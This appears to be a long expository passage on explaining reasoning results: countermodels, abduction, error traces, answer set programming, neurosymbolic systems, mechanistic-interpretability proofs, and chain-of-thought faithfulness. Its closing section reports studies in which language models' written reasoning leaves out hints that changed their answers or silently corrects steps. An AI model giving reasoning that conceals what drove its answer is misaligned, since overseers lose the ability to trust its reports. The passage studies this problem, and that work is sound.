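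One example compares Parkinson's disease with progressive supranuclear palsy, which doctors can find hard to tell apart. In the ontology, both are neurological diseases that reduce mobility and involve a build-up of protein. Parkinson's also causes tremor and involves alpha protein, while the palsy impairs speech and involves tau protein, which forms small tubes. The ontology doesn't entail that Parkinson's is a kind of supranuclear palsy, and there are four ways to show why.

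| View | What it keeps about Parkinson's | What it keeps about the palsy |
|---|---|---|
| One example | everything | nothing |
| Two examples | everything | everything |
| Difference | what it shares with the palsy | everything |
| Flat difference | what it shares with the palsy | details only as far as the first difference |

To get the first view, a program starts at the object for Parkinson's, keeps everything it can reach through relations, and then removes the relations the view doesn't need. The flat difference shows that the palsy involves tau protein but leaves out the tubes, because the type of protein already distinguishes the diseases.

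The two difference views are easier to read, but they are no longer strictly countermodels because they leave out the tremor that, according to the ontology, Parkinson's causes. To check that the conclusion doesn't follow, a reader would need the larger model.

The Evee plug-ins can also draw countermodels as graphs. *Explaining Reasoning Results for OWL Ontologies with EVEE* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2024) shows one for a spicy American pizza that the reasoner doesn't classify as a spicy pizza. One of its toppings is both mozzarella and tomato, which is possible because the ontology doesn't state that a cheese topping can't also be a vegetable topping. The user can add that statement and have the program redraw the graph. A countermodel can therefore also reveal gaps in an ontology that the user wasn't looking for.

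### Naming the missing premise

A countermodel doesn't always show clearly how to repair the ontology. When a knowledge base KB does not entail a conclusion α, abduction can suggest a repair by finding a set of statements H, called a hypothesis, such that KB and H together entail α. H must not contradict KB, since a contradiction entails everything, and it must not simply restate α.

For the spicy American pizza, one hypothesis is that every such pizza has a chilli topping. There may be infinitely many others, so programs need a way to narrow the search. One of Evee's methods lets the user choose which terms a hypothesis may contain, and another looks for hypotheses with a direct connection to the conclusion.

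Many of the remaining hypotheses can still be silly. Borgwardt and colleagues used an ontology of films in which every hunting film shows a dog, a rider and a killing, and films that show violence get an age rating of 16. It doesn't follow that hunting films get this rating, because the ontology doesn't include the fact that killing is violence. The abduction program listed 14 possible additions, including "every killing is violence", "every dog is violence" and "every rider is a fight". Any of the 14 would make the conclusion follow, so only someone who knows about films can choose between them.

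Čyras and colleagues distinguish between asking why a system didn't reach a different result and asking how to change the system so that it does. A countermodel answers the first question, and abduction answers the second.

### Do these explanations help people?

In Study V, Borgwardt and colleagues recruited 63 students from a logic course at TU Dresden and divided them at random into three groups. All the students saw examples of conclusions that don't follow from a small ontology about pizzas or films. One group also saw countermodels, another saw hypotheses from abduction, and the third saw no explanation. The students then had to decide which of several similar statements followed.

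The countermodel group averaged 21.5 out of 24 points, the abduction group 20.8 and the group without explanations 21.2. The differences were not significant. Students without explanations already got 88 per cent of the points, which left little room for explanations to improve the scores. The researchers had also planned for 158 participants, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students rated countermodels slightly more helpful, but the researchers treat this only as a possible hint.

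Study VI was closer to real work. Alrabbaa and colleagues interviewed 18 people aged 23 to 74, all of whom had used Protégé before, while they repaired an ontology about pizzas, animals or university lectures. Each person worked once with no explanation, once with countermodels and once with abduction. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred countermodels to no explanation. Ten preferred abduction to countermodels, and six preferred countermodels.

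When participants had no help, they complained that they had to find all the relevant concepts and keep them in mind. They liked the overview that the countermodel graphs gave, but some graphs confused them. With abduction, they could add a suggested statement directly to the ontology, though they found it awkward to choose the permitted terms.

The task may have favoured abduction, because participants had to make a conclusion follow and abduction gives them statements that do this. Someone who only wanted to understand why the conclusion was missing might have chosen differently. The study recorded what participants said about the tools but didn't measure whether they understood the ontologies better.

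### Finding the fault in an error trace

Engineers who verify designs use a different kind of countermodel, the error trace, which is the sequence of steps a model checker returns when a design can fail. If the design is supposed to do something eventually, the trace must describe a run in which it never does. Such a trace usually ends in a loop, and *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019) notes that people call it "lasso-shaped".

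An error trace proves that the design has a fault, but it can be hard to read because it lists the value of every variable at every step. Here is a short invented trace for a lift that must never move with its doors open.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Button pressed | no | yes | no | no |
| Doors open | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving | no | no | no | yes |

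Only two of the 16 values matter for the failure: at step 3, the doors are open and the lift is moving. If we change either of them, this trace no longer breaks the rule. Changing the floor or the button makes no difference.

Testing one change at a time isn't always enough. If the trace continued and the lift also moved with its doors open at step 4, changing a value at step 3 would not remove the failure. Theories of causation therefore allow other changes first. If we close the doors at step 4, the values at step 3 determine whether the trace breaks the rule.

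Shoham Ben-David and colleagues turned this idea into a tool that marks the causes of a failure with red dots on the trace. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the tool became part of IBM's RuleBase verification software and that users relied on it extensively. Finding the exact causes takes too long for an interactive tool, so it approximates them in one pass through the trace. The approximation is correct in all but contrived examples.

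The tool analyzes only the trace, not the design that produced it. In the lift example, it would show the engineer where the rule was broken, but not why the doors stayed open. *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* describes a broader method, which compares the traces that break a property to find what events, in what order, lead to the failure.

Researchers at Bosch tried a method that connects a trace to the engineers' own requirements. The model checker checked whether the requirements for the parts of a system together imply the requirement for the whole. When they didn't, the program named the components and requirements at fault and highlighted the states and variables involved. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023), 13 engineers who knew formal methods saw both the raw output and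 this explanation. Most said the explanation helped them understand better and more quickly. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this came from seeing the problem a second time.

### Conclusions that hold in a chosen model

People use answer set programming for planning, scheduling and configuration. It involves searching for particular models rather than determining what is true in all of them. A programmer describes a problem with rules, and a solver returns answer sets, also called stable models, each of which is a solution. In these rules, "not" before a statement means that the statement cannot be derived.

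*Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (Fandinno and Schulz, 2018) discusses a program containing three rules whose letters could stand for statements about a shop.

1. The shop is open.
2. If the shop is open and Ben is not working, Ann is working.
3. If Ann is not working, Ben is working.

To test a guess about what is true, we delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, then remove the "not" conditions from the other rules. If we can derive exactly what we guessed from the remaining rules, the guess is an answer set.

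| Guess | What the remaining rules give | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|
| open, Ann works | open, Ann works | yes |
| open, Ben works | open, Ben works | yes |
| open, both work | open | no |
| open, neither works | open, both work | no |

Suppose the solver returns the first answer set, and Ben asks why Ann is working. Part of the answer is that the shop is open and Ben is not working, so Rule 2 applies. But the only reason Ben is not working is that Ann is, so the explanation is circular unless it assumes that Ben is not working. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) introduced such assumptions for statements that the solver has guessed and for which no meaningful explanation exists.

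Ann's shift is therefore derived from one fact and one assumption, and the solver could equally have assumed the opposite. Fandinno and Schulz point out that, because solvers guess and check, the obvious answer to "why this solution?" is just that it meets the definition of an answer set.

Current tools differ in how they treat the assumption. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) compares them on a program about a 25-year-old donkey. Its owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless its owner sells it. The three tools below explain why the owner sells this donkey.

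- xclingo gives the reasons that it is a donkey and that it is old.
- xASP2 gives the same reasons and marks "the donkey is not a musician" as an assumption.
- s(CASP) writes that there is no evidence that the donkey is a musician, because it assumes that the owner sells it.

xclingo's explanation is the shortest but the most misleading, because a reader might think the rules left no alternative. xASP2 is designed to show its assumptions and keep them few. It looks for a minimal set of statements that, when assumed false, let the rules rebuild the whole answer set (Alviano, Trieu and colleagues, 2023, *Explanations for Answer Set Programming*).

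A reader may also want to know why the donkey was sold rather than made a musician. If we add a rule that no donkey over 21 can be a musician, selling it becomes the only solution. A contrastive explanation gives the rules that lead to the sale and says that the donkey could have been a musician without the age limit. xclingo's explanation would still include only the fact that the donkey is old.

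Hidden assumptions matter more in law. *XAI-LAW* (2026) presents a program that uses xclingo and xASP, the predecessor of xASP2, to explain verdicts. Programmers can attach a plain sentence to each rule, and xclingo arranges these sentences in a tree that shows, for example, why Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice. When a legal concept is vague, the program can return several consistent outcomes. A defendant would then need to know which assumptions distinguish the verdict from the other outcomes.

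Leaving details out of an explanation can help if they don't affect the result. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught people to classify invented types of flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants saw two explained examples of each kind and then classified six new ones without explanations. Some explanations were complete, some left out irrelevant details, some merged details that had the same effect, such as "water or mud", and some did both. Merging details made people more accurate, and removing irrelevant ones made them faster. Every group received explanations, so the study doesn't show how people would have done without them.

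### Do people reason with rules or with models?

Whether people find a derivation or a model easier to follow may depend on how they reason on their own, which psychologists disagree about. *A New Look to a Classic Issue* describes the two main theories of deduction. Lance Rips, as well as Martin Braine and David O'Brien, proposed that people apply mental rules, a kind of natural logic, step by step. Philip Johnson-Laird proposed that people imagine the possibilities the premises allow and draw conclusions from those.

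A mental model is a representation in someone's head, but reasoning with mental models resembles checking models in logic. The term goes back to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who thought that the mind runs small-scale models of the world to predict what will happen. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, however, Craik thought that reasoning depends on verbal rules, which is closer to the view that people reason by derivation.

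Model and rule theories explain the same mistakes differently. "If p then q" allows three possibilities: p and q are both true, only q is true, or neither is true. According to Johnson-Laird's model theory, people usually start with just the first because their working memory is limited. That is enough to infer q from p. To infer "not p" from "not q", they also have to think of the case in which neither is true, and many people don't. Rule theorists reply that people have no direct rule for this inference. They have to suppose p, infer q and notice the contradiction with "not q", which takes more steps.

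An experiment by Victoria Bell supports the idea that thinking about possibilities helps people reason. Bell taught people to draw the possibilities that the premises allow, which took about two minutes. *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them* reports that they then got 95 per cent of inferences right, compared with 63 per cent in a control group. They were also faster, at about 15 seconds per inference instead of 24. The method worked even when they couldn't use pencil and paper.

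This is good evidence that people can quickly learn to reason with models, but it doesn't show that they reason this way without being taught. It also lacks a comparison with two minutes of training in rules.

Later evidence counts against Johnson-Laird's explanation of the harder inference. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* found that as students studied advanced mathematics, they became less likely to infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". If the inference depends on thinking of more possibilities, studying mathematics would have to make people worse at thinking of them, which seems unlikely. The finding doesn't particularly support mental rules either. The study favours a third account, in which people judge "if p then q" by supposing p and asking how likely q is.

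*Reasoning beyond clicks* found that when people explain such inferences in their own words, they mention counterexamples more often than probabilities. Some rejected valid conclusions because they could think of exceptional circumstances. This supports mental models over theories based on probability, if people describe their reasoning accurately. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* finds no real consensus and argues that different people use different strategies.

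Even if Johnson-Laird is right that people reason by imagining models, models should be easy to understand only when there are few of them. But to see that a conclusion doesn't follow, a reader needs to imagine only one model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

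## Does a proof explain the output of a neural network?

The methods described so far all start from statements that someone wrote in a logical language. A neural network contains no such statements. It turns its input into numbers and passes them through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples.

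We could write out this arithmetic as a proof that the network outputs "cat" for a certain picture. The proof would be valid and faithful, but for a large network it would contain billions of multiplications, without any reference to ears or whiskers. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs with larger steps that mean something to a reader.

### Logic in the structure or in the training

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with logical rules. Marra and colleagues divide these systems by how they use the rules. Proof-based systems use derivations to design the network, while model-based systems turn the rules into constraints that influence its training.

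Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks (KBANN), an early proof-based system, turns a derivation into a network. For the alarm example, KBANN creates a unit for each statement and links the units in the same pattern as the proofs of "Mary calls". It then sets the weights so that the network gives the same answers as the rules. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, the unit for "Mary calls" can add its two inputs and switch on only when the total is above 1.5, so the alarm must ring and Mary must hear it. The unit for the alarm can switch on above 0.5, so either a burglary or an earthquake is enough.

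At this stage, the units that are on trace a derivation. But KBANN also adds spare units and links with weights of zero, which training can bring into use if the rules are incomplete. After training, an answer may depend partly on units that don't correspond to any stated rule, so the original proof may no longer be a faithful account of it.

Model-based systems put the rules into the loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing and that training tries to reduce. Suppose a network has to decide which one of three animals is in a picture, and gives them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If we treat these as independent, the probability that exactly one of the three answers is true is

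p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₃) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃.

Each term is the probability of one model of the constraint "exactly one animal". A method called semantic loss adds the negative logarithm of this sum to the usual loss as a penalty. For the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is about 0.58 and the penalty is 0.54. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.96 and the penalty is only 0.04, so training pushes the network towards definite answers. Training can do this even with unlabelled pictures.

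Once training is over, the system no longer uses the constraint. The network outputs three numbers without a derivation, and they can violate the constraint, for example by giving two animals a probability of 0.9 in a new picture. Marra and colleagues describe a trade-off between proof-based and model-based systems. Designers of proof-based systems know where the logic is and can change a rule without retraining the network, but model-based systems often work better on large problems.

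Many systems don't belong clearly to one side of this split. DeepProbLog, for example, finds proofs with logical rules and uses a network to supply the probabilities of the basic facts. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) proposes a single definition that covers both DeepProbLog and semantic loss. Both select the possible situations that satisfy a logical formula and add up the weights that a network gives those situations. So although DeepProbLog finds proofs, its probabilities, like ProbLog's, are sums over situations.

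Networks combined with logic are also less transparent than supporters of the approach hoped. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies into five classes by whether a person could read what passed between the network and the logic and follow how the system reached its decision. They put 74 studies in the lowest class, 110 in the next, and only seven in the top three. They assigned the classes by judging each design, not by testing it with readers.

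### A network that settles into a proof

Besold and colleagues made their remark that a proof can be seen as an explanation while discussing networks that Gadi Pinkas began developing in 1991. These networks produce complete derivations. Each unit is on or off, and every state of the network has a number called its energy. The units switch in a way that tends to lower the energy until the network settles into a stable state.

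Pinkas showed how to choose the weights so that the energy measures how many constraints a state breaks. Suppose the constraints are "X or Y", with a penalty of 2, and "if X and Y, then Z", with a penalty of 1. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the energy is

E = 2(1 − X)(1 − Y) + XY(1 − Z).

The energy is 2 if X and Y are both off, 1 if they are both on and Z is off, and 0 in every other state. When the network reaches an energy of 0, its state is a model of the two constraints.

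Pinkas obtained proofs by using constraints that describe a valid proof. Each line must be a statement from the knowledge base or follow from two earlier lines by resolution, and the last line must answer the question. The network still searches for a model, but a model of these constraints is a proof.

In an example from Besold and colleagues, the knowledge base contains two rules: everyone's mother is their parent, and a parent of a parent is a grandparent. When asked for a grandparent of Anne, the network can settle into a state that encodes these five lines.

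1. Anne's mother is a parent of Anne (from the rule about mothers).
2. If Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother, and Anne's mother is a parent of Anne, then Anne's mother's mother is a grandparent of Anne (from the rule about grandparents).
3. If Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother, then she is a grandparent of Anne (from 1 and 2).
4. Anne's mother's mother is a parent of Anne's mother (from the rule about mothers again).
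5. Anne's mother's mother is a grandparent of Anne (from 3 and 4).

The number of units the network needs grows roughly in proportion to n log k, where n is the number of lines in the proof and k is the number of statements in the knowledge base.

Although the derivation is valid and fairly easy to read, the units for all five lines changed together until they fitted, rather than in order from line 1 to line 5. The lines explain why Anne's grandmother is a correct answer, but an engineer who wanted to know why the network settled there would have to look at the changes in energy. Given only the cues "Anne" and "mother", the network may settle on any of several conclusions, such as that Anne's mother is her parent or that Anne has a grandparent.

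The search can also fail, because the network may get stuck in a state where some constraints are still broken but every small change would make things worse. Besold and colleagues note that such networks are not guaranteed to find a solution in finite time.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

In Pinkas's example, people supplied the words "Anne" and "mother" and the rules for using them. Many current systems have to get their symbols from pictures. For example, a network labels a picture from a car's camera "red light" or "pedestrian", and a logical component uses these labels to determine whether the car should stop. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that explanations from such a system are faithful to its logical steps but don't show how the network arrived at its symbols.

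The symbols may not mean what their names suggest. People usually train these systems only on the correct final answers, because labelling every object in every picture is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong. Suppose the rule is that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network could learn to output "red light" whenever either is present, and never output "pedestrian". The car would still stop at all the right times. In a reasoning shortcut like this one, the system gives correct answers that obey the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to the symbols.

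When this car stops for a pedestrian, it derives that it must stop from the premises that there is a red light and that cars must stop at red lights. The inference is valid and the conclusion is right, but there is no red light. The explanation would mislead a passenger about what the car had detected.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. An ambulance in an emergency may go through a red light if there are no pedestrians. An ambulance using this network would mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

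More training examples sometimes rule out a shortcut. Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, that a 4 and a 5 make 9 and that a 3 and a 2 make 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings fit the examples, and only one is intended. A third example, in which two 4s make 8, would settle how to read a 4, because only 4 added to itself makes 8. No such example exists for the driving rule. It treats pedestrians and red lights the same way, so the shortcut survives even if the training pictures include every combination of the two.

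*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and treats the search for them as a constraint-solving problem. If the solver finds a second assignment of meanings that satisfies all the constraints, that assignment works like a countermodel, showing that the rules don't fix what the symbols mean.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tested whether DeepProbLog had learned the intended concepts in two tasks, one about sums of handwritten digits and one about patterns of shapes. DeepProbLog's F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most instances of a concept and rarely reports it wrongly, was 4 per cent on the digits and 25 per cent on the shapes. The researchers then had the system compare pictures with labelled examples, and one example of each concept raised the scores to 96 and 94 per cent.

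Both tasks come from a collection designed for studying shortcuts, so they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues think its frequency in real applications is hard to judge. They also note that shortcuts do no harm where people need only correct answers in familiar conditions. But the meanings matter for an explanation, and nobody can check them from how often the final answers are right.

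A formal proof about the network doesn't remove the problem. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true. If the network never reports pedestrians, the theorem is true but doesn't protect them.

### Which parts of the input settle the output

A different kind of explanation leaves out symbols inside the network and relates the output directly to the input. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that guarantees the output once we fix their values, and that stops guaranteeing it if we remove any feature from the set. Formally, let κ be the function that the network computes, v the actual input and c = κ(v) the output. A set X of features guarantees the output if, for every possible input x,

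if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The explanation is a set X that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that does. (In the pizza example, abduction meant looking for missing premises. Here, the features are already part of the input.)

A classifier that computes "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 0). To find an explanation, a program can start with all three features fixed and try to free them one at a time.

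- If x₁ is free, the input could be (0, 1, 0), which gives 0. The program keeps x₁.
- If x₂ is free, the input could be (1, 0, 0), which gives 0. The program keeps x₂.
- If x₃ is free, the input could be (1, 1, 0) or (1, 1, 1), and both give 1. The program drops x₃.

The explanation is {x₁, x₂}. The input (1, 1, 1) has two explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}, and the order in which the program tries the features determines which one it finds.

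For a real network, a solver checks whether the output can change while the chosen features stay fixed. If the output can't change, those features guarantee it. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe the link between such sets of features and the minimal unsatisfiable subsets that explain contradictions.

An abductive explanation therefore resembles a justification. The user gets the premises x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 but no steps between them and the output. The solver may be able to log its search, but the logged steps would be about the network's weights. The explanation also doesn't depend on how the network works inside. A network that looked up all eight inputs in a table would have the same explanation as one that computed "and" and "or", because both give the same outputs.

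Combining a network with logic can make these explanations smaller and easier to find. Paul and colleagues give the example of a system that reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and decides whether the first is greater. The logical part outputs no, and only two of the six digits are needed to explain this. The first number starts with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second starts with 1, so it is at least 4. A second stage then finds, for each of these two digits, a set of pixels that makes the network read the digit as it did. This works because the network reads each digit separately.

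The same method reduces the solver's work. In a puzzle from the paper, a figure has to find the shortest path across a grid of 25 cells while avoiding ghosts. The full picture has 100 × 100 pixels with three colour values each, or 30,000 numbers. The network classifies one cell at a time, so the solver only has to reason about 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 numbers at once.

The main practical difficulty is still the size of the network. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that people often see size as a limitation of formal explanations, since many of the problems the solver has to solve can become exponentially harder as the network grows. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that exact methods for verifying networks still scale poorly to attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Faster methods use approximations, and sometimes can't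 confirm a guarantee that holds. A program that relied on one would have to keep a feature whenever it couldn't confirm the guarantee without it, so its explanation would be correct but might contain unnecessary features.

The definition also causes trouble because it covers every possible input, including ones that never occur. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in practice. Fixing x₁ alone would determine the output in every real case, but the explanation must still include x₂ because the definition also covers the input (1, 0, 0), which never occurs. With pictures, most combinations of pixel values look like static, and a set of pixels that guarantees the output "cat" even when the other pixels are static may be very large. Researchers can restrict the guarantee to inputs within a small distance ε of the actual one. This usually makes the solver's task easier but weakens the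 explanation, because the features may not determine the output for a picture just outside that distance.

### Proofs about a whole network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove this without trying every input.

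The experiment used 151 small networks, each trained to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were transformers, the type used for language models, with a single attention layer. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences.

The researchers examined the networks' parameters and found that the networks worked in two steps. The attention layer gives each number in the sequence a weight that depends mainly on its size, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the sequence 3, 12, 7, 10, the 12 therefore gets about 3.4² ≈ 12 times as much weight as the 10, and far more than the others. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so the largest number contributes most and becomes the answer.

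A proof can use more or less of this account. The most direct proof uses none of it and runs the network on every sequence. Another divides the network into its separate paths and uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. If the network is right whenever all the numbers other than the largest and the last are replaced by a single number from the sequence, it is also right for the original sequence. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, or roughly 64³ = 262,144 cases. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the numbers, which lets them group many smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

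| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 140 trillion | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Treat smaller numbers together | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column estimates how much of the network's behaviour the proof has to take as given. A proof that tries every sequence treats the network as a list of 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or about a billion unrelated numbers. Across 102 kinds of proof, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the mechanism. The parts of the proof they couldn't shorten also matched parts of the network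 they didn't understand, such as exactly how it does the copying.

The shorter proofs guarantee less, although the networks are just as accurate. The gap comes from assuming the worst case for each part of a network separately. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two always cancel out, but a proof that treats them separately must allow for y being 0 in the first and 10 in the second, which gives −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same y can consider them together and get 0. A similar trick accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

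Understanding a network doesn't always remove the gap. Many of its small errors seem to have no pattern, and a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up in the same direction. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 could add up to 1, even if they nearly always cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle, because these worst-case errors can grow from layer to layer until the guarantee is useless.

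These proofs are better explanations than a list of 16 million correct answers, much as the short argument about the digit 7 is better than counting every 7. But even the shortest proof takes about two million operations, so people understand its plan and leave the rest to a computer. Gross and colleagues learned the mechanism before writing the proofs, and they report that the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights. The proofs did give them a way to measure their account of the mechanism, because among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate simplification of the network tended to give stronger guarantees.

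### Work since 2024

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks that learn group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed account of how these networks work led to a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

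That later paper tries to remove the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of the first network as a combination of a few features. The paper shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof. But for a whole network, the errors are so large that the proof guarantees nothing useful. It gives a meaningful guarantee only within certain single layers.

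One source of error is that several features act on the same unit at once. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a unit accounted for 30 per cent of the feature activity there on average. The researchers raised this to 60 per cent by penalising overlap when they trained the crosscoder, with almost no loss of accuracy in its description. This should make proofs easier, but it also changes the description to suit the proof.

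In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) goes further and changes the network. One task is to decide whether the next quotation mark should be single or double. In a network with about 8,000 weights, a solver confirmed that a small group of connections, or circuit, agreed with a simple program on all 128 inputs, and that each connection was necessary for at least one input. Attempts to verify a much larger trained network, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, failed. Somani then replaced some of its attention components with short programs and adjusted only the parts that use their output. After these changes, a circuit with three connections passed the same checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

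Somani states that this result is about a network built for verification, not the original one. The experiments also show that correct answers aren't enough to establish that a program installed in a network explains its output. When Somani installed programs in the small network and retrained it in the ordinary way, its answers recovered, but it could produce them without using the programs, so it would have been wrong to offer the programs as the explanation.

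The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". It is looking for mathematical explanations that can be used to estimate how a network typically behaves, rather than to prove what happens in the worst case. Someone making such an estimate could assume that errors with no pattern mostly cancel out.

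The obvious alternative to such an estimate is to run the network on random inputs and count the correct answers. This is accurate and takes little computation, but it explains nothing. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 weights each. One of them, with 432 weights, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if a method could use the weights to estimate this network's accuracy as well as random testing does. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that is more efficient than random testing for some networks with random weights. Trained networks remain a key challenge, and the paper suggests that explaining them will probably require information about how training shaped their weights.

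## Is a language model's written reasoning a derivation of its answer?

Researchers can prove very little about the calculations inside a large language model, but most current language models write out a series of steps before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, often looks like a derivation. In a typical example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the longest side is √(5² + 12²) = √169 = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

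When a prover derives a conclusion by applying rules, each step follows from the ones before it, and the steps produce the conclusion. A language model's written reasoning can have either of these properties without the other.

| | The steps produced the answer | The steps did not produce the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Every step follows** | The language model works out 13 and uses it to get 30. | The question gives away the answer, 30. The language model would have given it whatever steps it wrote. |
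| **Some step does not follow** | The language model adds 5 and 12 to get 17 for the longest side, and uses this to get 34. | The language model writes that the longest side is 16, then adds 13 instead and gets 30. |

The steps that lead to 34 are wrong but faithful, so a reader can find the mistake that caused the wrong answer. The steps that contain 16 do not fully explain the answer, because something other than the written calculation supplied the 13. Barez and colleagues report that Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated corrections like this in real chains of thought.

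Whether an answer is right doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed 1,303 chains of thought, produced by four language models, that human annotators had labelled as faithful or not. The annotators judged the reasoning unfaithful for 107 of the 789 right answers (14 per cent) and 233 of the 514 wrong ones (45 per cent). These labels are judgements, because annotators can't observe a model's computation directly. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which calculates a measure of faithfulness instead, found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was right.

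### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually investigate what produced an answer by changing something in the question and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The explanations never mentioned the pattern, but gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked, even when it was wrong.

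In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the answer switches to C when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39 per cent. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

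Language models without this training seem to mention hints even less. James Chua and Owain Evans compared the two kinds in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Barez and colleagues report Chua and Evans's figures as 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the training.

Young repeated Anthropic's test with 12 language models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning mentioned the hint in between 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. This rate depended more on how developers had trained a language model than on its size. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually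 not learn about the hint.

These percentages are rough. Young found that three ways of deciding whether reasoning mentions a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. But even the highest result leaves about one case in ten in which the reasoning omits a hint that changed the answer.

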